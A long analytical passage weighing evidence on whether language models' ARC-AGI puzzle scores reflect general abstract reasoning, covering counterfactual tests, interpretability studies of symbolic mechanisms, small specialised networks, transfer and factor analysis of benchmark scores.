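Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, offered a different explanation. To find the letter two places after k in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to count along a list, and language models were known to count badly. So the models might have failed at counting rather than at analogy. They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to look up the positions of letters, and it then did about as well as people.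 GPT-4 did much worse without code.

GPT-4 followed an unintended, less abstract rule that still fitted the example in 46% of its errors. The figure was similar, at 39%, for people in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

The reply makes it hard to argue that GPT-4 could only repeat puzzles from its training data, since GPT-4 solved puzzles in an alphabet that hardly anyone had used. Its support for the claim about counting is weaker, because the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than their access to code. The researchers told the version without code to give only the answer. The version with code could reason at length first, and they regenerated its response whenever it declined to answer. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra reasoning. The test with code also had only 120 puzzles.

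Hodel and West still have a point about breadth. A person who understands "move two places along" can do it in any alphabet without tools, so a model that needs a program to do so has a more limited form of the ability. But the dispute shows that a score can fall after an irrelevant change for at least two reasons. The model may never have learned the intended rule, or the change may have required another skill, such as counting or reading odd notation. Either could explain GPT-5.2's drop on the symbol test.

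### Overfitting without memorising

A private test set is supposed to rule out contamination, because nobody can train on puzzles they have never seen. Chollet and colleagues argue in their report on the 2025 competition that this protection has weakened. Overfitting normally means that a model has learned its training examples so closely that it does badly on anything else. They describe a newer form, in which a model does well on the hidden test without memorising any of it.

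The private puzzles resemble the public ones because the same people made them for the same purpose. A reasoning model can adapt to tasks somewhat different from those it knows, so if it has trained on enough public puzzles, including ones that developers generated by computer, it can solve private ones too. Its score then reflects a real ability to solve puzzles of this kind, but is weaker evidence of how it would handle other kinds.

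Chollet and colleagues cite as evidence a line from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reads "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The prompt contained only grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet the model used the colours that ARC-AGI conventionally assigns to 3 and 6, so its training data must have included a good deal of ARC material. This shows that the model recognised the test, but not that it knew any answers. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much the familiarity helped or tell whether developers intended it.

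They still regard the progress as genuine. Earlier language models had plenty of public puzzles available but scored close to zero, so familiarity with the format can't be enough. In their view, a high score requires both some ability to adapt and plenty of similar material, and we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

### Using a rule in five ways

Someone who understands a rule can normally do more with it than fill in one grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tests whether models can too. The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", a term Mancoridis and colleagues introduced in 2025 for cases where a model gives answers that would indicate understanding in a person but fails on closely related questions.

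The researchers took the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and asked models to use each rule in five ways. With the invented puzzle about the largest shape, these would be:

1. *Definition*: write a program that cuts out the largest shape from any suitable grid.
2. *Classification*: look at five new pairs of grids and say which ones follow the rule.
3. *Constrained generation*: make up a new pair that follows it.
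4. *Editing*: repair a pair that breaks it, without changing too much.
5. *Inversion*: given only an output, such as the shape made of 7s, draw an input that could have produced it.

Software checks the answers. For each task, one program generates new examples and another applies the correct rule. A model passes a task only if it succeeds in all five ways.

The researchers also wrote 50 new tasks, which they call P-ARC, so that no model could have trained on them. The table gives each model's results on both sets.

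| Model | Public tasks: correct grid | Public tasks: all five | New tasks: correct grid | New tasks: all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

On the public tasks, requiring models to pass all five lowers their scores by 25 to 52 points and changes their ranking. Gemini and Claude score almost the same on ordinary grids but differ by about 20 points on the full test. Kimi scores lowest on ordinary grids but nearly twice as high as MiniMax on the full test.

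Much of the drop comes from the all-or-nothing scoring, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each part would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models passed all five parts more often than their separate pass rates would predict if the parts were independent. Saying that GPT-5.4 understands only 47% of the rules would therefore be a poor summary of its result.

The researchers tested whether asking GPT-5.4 different kinds of questions about a rule exposes more failures than repeating one kind. On 20 tasks the model had already passed, five questions of different kinds revealed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five questions of the same kind. The difference is statistically significant but small. Most of the failures found in this comparison reflect unreliability that repeating one kind of question would also reveal.

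The researchers put more weight on cases where a model wrote a program that passed the task's examples but then got something else wrong. On the public tasks, the wrong answers agreed with the model's own program only 21% of the time. The researchers took this to mean that models contradict rules they have correctly written as code. But a correct program will disagree with a wrong answer almost by definition, so the low figure was to be expected. How often the wrong answers occurred matters more. Models that had written such a program failed to make up a valid new example in 16% of cases on the public tasks and 40% on the new ones, calculated from the researchers' counts.

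That is a real weakness, but an ambiguous one, because the model answered each question in a fresh session. It never saw its own program and had to work out the rule again, whereas a person who had solved the puzzle a minute earlier would usually remember the solution. The inconsistency may be the same one that appeared in o3's repeated runs, where the model found the intended rule one time and a different rule the next.

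The drop in scores on the new tasks fits the idea that familiarity inflates scores on public puzzles, but doesn't prove it. The researchers estimate that their tasks are harder than those of ARC-AGI-1 and easier than those of ARC-AGI-2, so some of the drop must come from difficulty. They also didn't formally study how people did on the tasks. They showed each one to at least one colleague who hadn't written it, usually two or three, and kept it if anyone produced the correct grid. Nobody knows how many people would pass all five parts, one of which requires writing a Python program.

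Even experts can disagree about how broadly a rule applies. In one public task, every demonstration is a three-by-three grid, and the position of a grey cell in each row decides the row's new colour. One existing example generator produces only grids of that size, while another extends the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. Both versions fit the demonstrations. When the researchers tested the models' programs on the broader kind of example across the whole set, accuracy fell to about 3%. They did not treat this as a failure by the models, because a solver would have little reason to guess the wider rule.

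### Newer models and hidden games

The newest models in any of these studies are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which PotARCin tested mostly at low reasoning effort. None covers GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 or the other models that came close to full marks later in 2026. Those models may take fewer shortcuts. More reasoning helps on PotARCin, where Claude's score on the full test dropped from 37.6% to 21.8% without it.

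But a higher score doesn't guarantee an equal improvement in the rules a model finds. When o3's reasoning effort rose from low to medium on ConceptARC, without Python, its score on text tasks rose by 8.8 points. The published percentages imply that only about 3.3 of those points were correct answers with the intended rule, and the rest came with unintended or wrong rules. This is one comparison of an older model, and the runs vary, but it is a reason to ask newer models for their rules as well as their answers.

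ARC-AGI-3 makes both problems easier to detect. Its private games deliberately use different mechanics from the public ones, which reduces the similarity between public and private tasks that Chollet and colleagues blame for overfitting on the grid puzzles. A shortcut also has to work on more than one level, and Claude Opus 4.7's mistaken theory of the game ka59 did not. Astra would have had difficulty playing as efficiently as it did with the Provider Adapter if its rules had failed on the next example half the time.

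This is indirect evidence, since a player can win with an unintended rule, and developers could train a model on many similar games. The checks used on the grid puzzles would apply here too. Testers could recolour a game, reassign its keys or ask the model to explain the rules after each level, then see whether it plays as well as before and whether its explanation matches the game.

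## Whether the process inside is more than pattern matching

Some critics would not accept a model's scores as evidence of general intelligence even if it passed all of those checks, because they object to how it gets its answers. They think a language model produces a statistical approximation of what a person would write, and that doing this well is different from being intelligent.

### The pigeon argument

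Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, use an example from 1960s psychology, in which two researchers trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen. A person would do this using a concept that has many other uses, but the pigeons' success doesn't show that they could do anything except sort pictures.

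The argument has roughly three premises:

1. Different processes can produce the same behaviour.
2. General intelligence depends on the process, so behaviour alone can't establish it.
3. Language models match human behaviour by a process of the wrong kind.

The first two imply that scores cannot show general intelligence. With the third, it follows that current models don't have it.

The first premise is true. Claude Sonnet 4 found the middle cell of a row by sorting digits and got the same answer as a person who looked at the middle.

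The second is weaker than it looks. If we doubted that the pigeons had a useful concept of a person, we could give them another task that needed one, such as picking out the photographs with two people. If they failed, their behaviour would have shown us their limits. So the example shows that one narrow test isn't enough, but it doesn't support the essay's stronger claim that behavioural similarity alone "provides no insight" into whether the process supports general intelligence. The essay also cites with approval Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, and that definition doesn't mention process.

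To support the third premise, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed on the classification, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still answered confidently. This difference matters to anyone who relies on such judgements. However, the researchers found it by studying behaviour more closely, and behavioural evidence is insufficient according to the argument. Someone has to look inside a model to find out what process it uses, and that process could differ from the human one and still be general.

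### Chollet's two kinds of abstraction

*How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) gives a more specific account of what the models lacked, distinguishing two ways of seeing that different things are alike.

*Value-centric abstraction* measures how close things are on a continuous scale. We use it to recognise a face or sense that a chess move is promising. *Program-centric abstraction* compares procedures step by step to find an exact match in their structure. Chess players use it to calculate what happens after each move. Good players need both, because intuition picks out the few moves worth calculating.

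The invented puzzle about the largest shape shows why the difference matters, because similarity between grids is a poor guide to its answer. Its demonstrations have different colours and shapes, but the same short program solves all of them. Changing two or three cells can also change which shape is largest while leaving the grid looking almost the same.

Chollet held that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, are very good at the first kind of abstraction and badly suited to the second. In his account, training fills the network with memorised programs, and a prompt retrieves the ones that fit it best. His example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said models could decode it only for the shifts that are common in online examples. Every ARC puzzle needs a program that nobody has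 written before, so retrieval would fail. He proposed having a neural network guide a search through possible programs.

In the same talk, in October 2024, Knoop said that no existing frontier approach, including OpenAI's o1, could beat ARC. Two months later, o3-preview scored high on it. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Chollet had underestimated neural networks or o3-preview had added the kind of search he was asking for, which was his guess at the time.

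Researchers can test a narrower version of the claim. If a network only measures similarity, it shouldn't contain anything that works like a variable in a program, which keeps its role whatever value it holds.

### Induction heads

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. An *attention head* is a small component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. A model with 7 billion weights typically has about a thousand attention heads.

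Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a simple mechanism that uses two heads. Suppose the text so far is "red owl tin red". The mechanism predicts "owl" as follows:

1. In an early layer, one head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The list for "owl" now includes the information "comes after red".
2. In a later layer, a second head compares the final "red" with these records and finds the match at "owl".
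3. The second head raises the probability that the next token is "owl".

The second head is called an *induction head*. It works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it isn't a table of memorised phrases. But its rule is very simple, since it only predicts that whatever followed the current token last time will follow it again.

Olsson and her colleagues suggested that looser versions of this mechanism, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning. They had good causal evidence for small models, but their evidence for large ones was mainly correlational. In the large models, induction heads formed at the same point in training when in-context learning suddenly improved.

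Later work doesn't support the suggestion for tasks learned from a few examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. In the models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads did little more harm than disabling random heads, as long as the researchers left another group of heads alone. That group produces *function vectors*, lists of numbers that encode the task. If researchers add the function vector for "give the opposite" to a prompt with no examples, the model tends to give opposites. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that only some of the heads that produce these vectors behave like induction heads.

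Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, and induction heads do matter for that. The two mechanisms are also related, because many function-vector heads start as induction heads early in training and change later. Still, copying what followed the same token earlier in the text can't be the main way these models learn a task from examples.

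### Turning tokens into variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it sequences like this one:

```
cup dog cup
pen sun pen
hat key ?
```

The answer is "hat", because the third word repeats the first, a rule researchers call ABA. In other prompts the third word repeats the second, which they call ABB. The words were random, so knowing which ones usually go together didn't help, but the model still got 95% right. Gary Marcus, one of the three critics who use the pigeon example, helped make this kind of pattern famous with a 1999 study of rule learning in seven-month-old infants.

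Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages, each carried out by different attention heads:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, turn tokens into variables. At the second "cup", they detect the match with the first word and record something like "this is an A".
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, find the pattern in the variables. Both examples ended in A, so they predict another A.
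3. *Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, look up the word that A stands for in the unfinished line, which is "hat".

The main test of this account used pairs of prompts such as "cup dog cup" and "dog cup cup". Both end in "cup", but the final "cup" is an A in the first and a B in the second. The researchers ran both prompts, then copied the output of the proposed symbol abstraction heads from the second run into the first. If these heads carried only the word "cup", the copying should have made no difference, but it shifted the model's preference from "hat" toward "key", the answer under the ABB rule.

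They also found that disabling the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When they disabled low-scoring heads from the same layers instead, they had to disable almost all of the model's heads to get the same effect.

This is strong evidence that the model separates a word from the role it plays, as a variable does. The separation is imperfect, because the first two kinds of head also carried some information about the particular words, and the researchers call the mechanism an approximate version of symbol processing. The task is also very small, with two possible rules and an answer that is always a word already in the prompt.

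Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a task that can't be solved by copying. They showed Google's Gemma-2 9B sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then asked for 3+3. The model usually answered 7, so it had learned to add one. Some attention heads detect the difference between the ordinary sum and the answer in the example, and others apply that difference to the new sum. With 16 examples, 86% of the model's answers followed the add-one rule. When the researchers replaced the output of six heads with what those heads produced on ordinary addition, the figure fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum every time.

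The same six heads contributed to other tasks, including a Caesar cipher with a shift of two and addition in base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7. Some sums have the same answer in base 8 as in ordinary arithmetic (60+16=76), while others need an adjustment (25+16 is 41 in ordinary arithmetic but 43 in base 8). The model gave the right answer for 93% of the sums that needed no adjustment, but for only 16% and 14% of the two kinds that did.

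Ye and colleagues describe this as an unintended shortcut. The model had a general mechanism for adjusting answers but hadn't learned when to use it. So finding a rule-like mechanism inside a model doesn't show that the model has the right rule.

### Abstract concepts that the model barely uses

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, report evidence to the contrary. They tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models on seven simple relations, such as opposites and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

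If a model solves these tasks with an abstract concept of "opposite", its function vector for opposites should be much the same in every format. But the vectors from open questions and from multiple choice had almost nothing in common. Some attention heads did represent "opposite" in a similar way across formats, but these were mostly not the heads that drove the answers. In Llama 3.1 70B, only one head ranked in the top 50 both for representing the concept consistently and for driving the answers.

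They then added each kind of vector to a prompt that ended with the word "salty". The function vector from English questions made "sweet" much more likely. The one from multiple-choice questions mainly made an opening bracket more likely, because the answers to those questions had started with one. The vectors from the more abstract heads made "sweet" more likely whichever format they came from, but had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of opposites.

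The researchers conclude that these models do form abstract concepts but seem to rely on something more tied to the format when they answer. This is consistent with the result on ABA patterns, because Yang and colleagues varied the words but kept the format fixed. They also found that their symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (correlation 0.82), so those heads may depend on the format too. That would fit GPT-5.2's results on ARC puzzles, where it solved fewer when symbols replaced the digits, although nobody has traced that drop to particular heads.

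### What training has to do with it

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns to see when variables appear. To detect them, they swapped the network's internal record of "A" for its record of "B" and counted how often the answer changed to the one the other rule would give. They call this the flip rate. The table gives it at the point when each network first reached 95% accuracy:

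| Different tokens in training | Rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |

These networks were all about equally accurate, but only some had variables. This clearly illustrates the first premise of the pigeon argument. The networks with low flip rates had found a statistical solution that worked on new examples, and they developed variables when the researchers kept training them well beyond that point.

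The same study also shows how behaviour can reveal the process. In one version, some tokens appeared only in role A during training and others only in role B. A network trained entirely this way with 100 tokens did well on new examples of the same kind but failed when the researchers reversed the roles, because it had learned which token goes where instead of the rule. A network trained on the same number of tokens without this restriction did not have this problem.

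Variety in the training data mattered more than the design of the network. Even a network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100%. This counts against the strongest form of Chollet's claim, since ordinary training produced something program-like without a separate search through programs. But the networks were tiny by current standards, reproduced only the first of the three stages in Llama, and applied the rule differently from the larger model.

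Research on the ARC puzzles themselves is less advanced. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) examines a small model built for such puzzles. The model stores each task as a list of numbers, which guides how it draws the output grid. When the researchers retrained only that list for a new puzzle, the list matched the puzzle's rule much better than when they retrained the whole model, which is the usual method. A test-time-trained model may therefore solve a puzzle without storing the rule in any one place where researchers could find it.

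### From small patterns to Astra

The largest models in these studies have about 70 billion weights, and in most of the tests they answered without writing out any reasoning. The experiments require access to a model's internal numbers, which OpenAI doesn't publish for GPT-6 Astra, so outside researchers can't repeat the tests on it.

The results provide a counterexample to the general claim that neural networks can only match surface features, which is enough to reject it. They don't show that variables of this kind explain Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3. A game takes many moves and a good deal of written reasoning, and a mechanism that completes "hat key" could play a small part in that or none. The critics' evidence has the same limit, because the heads tied to input format are also from older open models, and Astra may work differently.

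*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* argues that ARC scores are evidence of understanding only when they come with information about the mechanism. That seems too strict, since we often credit people with understanding without knowing how their brains do it. We do have more evidence about people, because someone who solves a puzzle has usually shown similar abilities elsewhere. A model lacks such a record, but evidence about its mechanism or a wider range of tests can partly make up for that.

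### Symbols in notes and code

A system can also use symbols without having any inside the network. In Greenblatt's harness, the symbols were in the Python programs that GPT-4o wrote. Such a program has exact variables, and the computer runs it exactly as written. GPT-4o could have written those programs by pattern matching alone, with the interpreter supplying the precision. This division of work is close to what Chollet recommended, and refinement loops that test and repair programs use a similar one.

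Written notes are an intermediate case, because the network has to read them as well as write them. Astra's note `extend8 to3` names a mechanism and gives it a value, much as a line of code would. We can't tell from the note whether the network represents the game in the same form internally, or even whether the note controls the next move, since a model can write one thing and do another. Outsiders could test whether the note controls the move, without access to the weights, by changing the 3 to a 4 and seeing whether Astra extends the mechanism further. This would be the written equivalent of swapping A for B inside a small network.

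Symbols in code count as much as symbols in the network if the claim is about the whole system, but not if it is about the network alone. We don't deny that someone can do long division because they need paper. But GPT-4's success with shuffled alphabets, for example, would carry over to another task only if the model could run code there and did so when needed.

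## How far the skill carries beyond the test

The argument's third premise is that if a model scores well on ARC-AGI by finding the intended rules, this ability transfers to other kinds of task. Transfer is *near* when the new task is much like the ones practised, and *far* when it looks quite different. For someone who has practised grid puzzles, solving a puzzle on a single row of cells would be near transfer, and finding a loophole in a contract would be far transfer.

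Gains in pattern recognition are steps toward general intelligence only if they produce far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks very different from the ones trained. A model can be good at both puzzles and contracts without far transfer, because its developers may have trained it on each. A broad ability and a large collection of narrow ones can therefore produce the same list of scores. When a model with a broad ability improves at one task, it should also get better at others, including ones that nobody trained it for, whereas developers have to train narrow skills separately.

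### Small networks that only do grid puzzles

Very small, specialised networks can also do well on puzzle tests, which is the strongest reason not to treat a high score as evidence of generality. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights that solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Its ARC-AGI-1 score is close to that of o3-preview's cheaper run, although o3-preview was tested on unpublished tasks.

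This model can't read or write words because its vocabulary has only 14 tokens, one for each of the ten colours and four for markers such as the start of a new row. The input gives each cell's row, column and grid number, so the model doesn't have to work out the layout from a string of digits. The developers trained it from scratch on ARC material, which they expanded by recolouring, rotating, reflecting and rescaling the grids.

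The system answers a puzzle by generating outputs for several transformed versions of it and reversing the transformations. It discards any outputs that break a pattern shared by all the demonstrations, such as a fixed ratio between input and output size, and ranks the rest. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one H100, a data-centre processor that usually rents for a few dollars an hour.

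The training data included the demonstrations from the evaluation tasks, though not the answers to the test inputs. During the test, the model gets only one demonstration alongside the test input. In the invented puzzle about the largest shape, a single demonstration fits several rules. The network presumably learned what it needed from the other demonstrations during training, and so had worked out much of the rule before the test question.

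The Tiny Recursive Model is about a tenth of that size, with 7 million weights. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that it scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 after about three days of training on four H100s. The network holds the input grid, its current answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. The final answer is the most common one across 1,000 altered versions of the puzzle.

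This network doesn't receive the demonstrations as input when it answers. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that researchers turn each demonstration into a separate training example. The only link from the demonstrations to the test input is a list of numbers that the network learned for that puzzle.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, replaced this list with a blank or random one, and the score of a released version of the model fell from 40% to 0%. A person who never saw the demonstrations would also score about zero, but the result does mean that the network can't attempt a new puzzle until someone trains it on the demonstrations. The repeated revision that gives the model its name added little at test time, raising the score from 38.25% after the first of its four cycles to 40.5% after the last.

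The best design also varied with the type of puzzle. One version of the network solved 87.4% of very hard sudokus after training on sudokus, but none of the mazes after training on mazes. A version with attention heads solved 74.7% of the sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes.

Chollet and colleagues describe an even smaller system, CompressARC, with 76,000 weights. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, so it can't be carrying over a skill from other tasks. After about 20 minutes of training per puzzle on a consumer graphics card, it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks.

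A high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require general ability, so the score alone can't show that a model has it. But a general model doesn't necessarily solve the puzzles the way a narrow system does. OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra for more than grid puzzles, though its training may have included many of them.

The small networks also fall well short of the best models on ARC-AGI-2, the harder test. Cognizant combined eight of its networks and reached about 80% on ARC-AGI-1 but only about 22% on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-6.2 scores 95.8%. These networks therefore don't show that a narrow system can reach that score, though one might.

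### Practising one task and testing another

A more direct way to study transfer is to train a model on one kind of task and see what else improves. Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *DIARC*, report results for three small open language models after training on large collections of ARC-style puzzles. Before this training, none of the three solved more than 7% of any puzzle set. Afterwards they scored as follows:

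| Puzzle set | Llama-3.2 | Minitron | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 59.4% | 71.3% | 96.3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 4.4% | 9.9% | 30.8% |
| MiniARC (5-by-5 grids) | 70.5% | 74.5% | 95.3% |
| ConceptARC | 58.1% | 60.4% | 96.5% |
| Puzzles by ARC enthusiasts | 23.9% | 34.8% | 58.7% |
| 1D-ARC (a single row of cells) | 51.7% | 57.1% | 42.8% |

The skill transfers to some extent. Qwen3's score on the single-row puzzles rose from 0.1% to 42.8%, although part of the gain probably came from learning to write answers in the right format.

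Qwen3 did best of the three models on every set except the single-row puzzles, where it did worst, even though those puzzles are meant to be a simplified form of the same task. The paper lists a GPT-4 score of 52% on them, but GPT-4 scored only 24% on ConceptARC, where Qwen3 scored 96.5%. The comparison is rough because the GPT-4 figures come from other researchers. Still, a model with a general skill at finding rules in grids would be unlikely to do so much worse when the grid has only one row.

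All six sets consist of coloured cells, so even a good result on all of them would show only near transfer. To test far transfer, researchers could give a general model extra practice on grids alone, then test it on contracts and medical questions. They would also need to compare it with a second copy of the model given the same amount of training on something else. The *DIARC* experiments don't include such a test.

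Mathematics provides some indirect evidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on writing and checking proofs in a bare logical notation that requires no mathematical knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini had previously scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, slightly ahead of o3. On the proofs, o4-mini consistently ranked in the bottom half. In one proof-writing task it scored 6%, while o3 scored 22%.

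This compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of practising mathematics. The proofs also demand exact notation, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often had a good plan for a proof but made errors in the formal steps. Still, o4-mini's near-perfect score on competition problems poorly predicted its performance on a closely related kind of reasoning.

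To explain uneven results like this, Chollet and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that reasoning models work reliably when their training data covers a subject well and the answers can be checked. Competition mathematics, programming and grid puzzles meet both conditions, so scores on them could rise together even if practice at one doesn't help with the others.

Later scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose hidden games differ from the public ones, are some evidence against this account. But a game still makes it clear when the player has won, and developers can create as many practice games as they like.

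### A common factor in the scores

Researchers have also looked for generality in the pattern of scores across models, using a method from psychology. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, was responsible.

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each person, or in this case each model, and a column for each test. It measures how strongly every pair of tests correlates, then looks for a hidden quantity that would account for as much of this pattern as possible. In a simple version of the method, if each pair among K tests has a correlation of r, the largest factor accounts for this share of the variation in scores:

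share = (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

With five unrelated tests, the share is 20%, or one test's worth. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the share is 60%. For people, it is typically between 40% and 60%.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 language models on five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten tests. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single factor, but some pairs of tests, such as two that both included mathematics, correlated more than that factor alone would predict.

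These results show that skills are correlated across models rather than randomly distributed among them. A model that is good at mathematics is usually good at programming too. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same correlation.

### What else could produce the factor

A common factor means that scores rise and fall together, which can happen even when no single ability connects them. In a group of children aged five to fifteen, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed would all correlate, because older children tend to have bigger feet, know more words and run faster.

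Later language models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed this trend over time, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. So release date explains part of that share, but a model that does better than expected for its release date on one test still tends to do so on the others.

Model size is another possible cause. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks, ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as they change places. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns adjusted for the number of weights in each model. Kearns concludes that the largest factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. That seems too strong, because size accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in that factor.

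In a revised analysis that includes size, the largest factor splits into two of similar importance, which account for 41% and 36% of the variation that the tasks share. But that analysis also rescales the scores in much the same way as log-odds. With the rescaling but without size, the split is almost the same, at 41% and 37%. The single dominant factor therefore seems to depend heavily on the scale of the scores.

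A factor can also appear with no common cause of this kind, as Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. If five tests each use 50 skills chosen at random from 100 unrelated ones, any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their correlation will be about 0.5. By the formula above, the largest factor will then account for about 60% of the variation, which is at the top of the usual human range, even though the example contains no general ability.

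Tests for language models overlap, since most require the model to understand a question and follow instructions about the answer. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* warns that many of them measure the same underlying factor. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer summarises, concluded that this factor is better described as achievement than as intelligence. They thought it resembled accumulated knowledge more than an ability to solve new problems.

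Krakauer goes further and argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four tests, the factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. However, the second figure comes from only four models, which he acknowledges are too few to confirm the change.

His other evidence is that once he removes the factor from the five tests, seven of the ten pairs correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24. But when five tests contribute about equally to a factor, as these do, removing it leaves correlations that average about −0.25, whatever the tests measure.

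Neither the five tests nor the 19 tasks include ARC-AGI puzzles, so these two studies can't show whether models that score higher on the puzzles also score higher elsewhere. They also compare different models, whereas the third premise is about what happens when a model improves at one thing.

### Astra's scores on other tests

GPT-6 Astra provides an informal check, because its score on ARC-AGI-3 was so much higher than its predecessor's. If the cause was a broad ability, Astra should have improved on most other tests that left it room to do so. OpenAI published these figures when it released the model:

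| Test | Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 73.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% | 26.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | – | 57.2% | 63.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work at a command line | 22.4% | 64.6% | 30.0% |
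| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% | – |

The percentages in Astra's column come from tests that don't share a scale, so a mathematics score more than double its score for professional work doesn't mean it is more than twice as good at mathematics. On OSWorld 2.0, a model gets credit for tasks it only partly completes, so one that got 70% of the way through every task could score 70% without finishing any. On Humanity's Last Exam, the score depends partly on which tools the model can use.

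Test designers also choose how hard the tasks are, and they often look for ones that current models fail. A score of 41.4% may therefore reflect a difficult test more than a weak ability. Human scores from the same group of people on every test would make the results easier to compare, but OpenAI's table includes none.

It's safer to compare models on the same test. Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. It also gained 42 points on Terminal-Bench Science and 23 on AutomationBench, but less than half a point on LifeSciBench, where it had plenty of room to improve. So Astra made large gains on some tests that look nothing like ARC-AGI-3, but far from all of them.

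Those gains may also have separate causes. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement at professional work partly to targeted training for professional environments. Better memory might explain some of the rest. On a test of finding details in texts of roughly 500,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and Sol 73.8%. Keeping track of a long history would help with both unfamiliar games and long computer tasks, even if the model were no better at inferring rules.

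The models' ranking also changes from test to test. Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 but about ten points lower on FrontierMath. Astra has the best FrontierMath score in OpenAI's table but the lowest of the four reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Someone who knew only the ARC-AGI-3 scores would have gotten both comparisons wrong.

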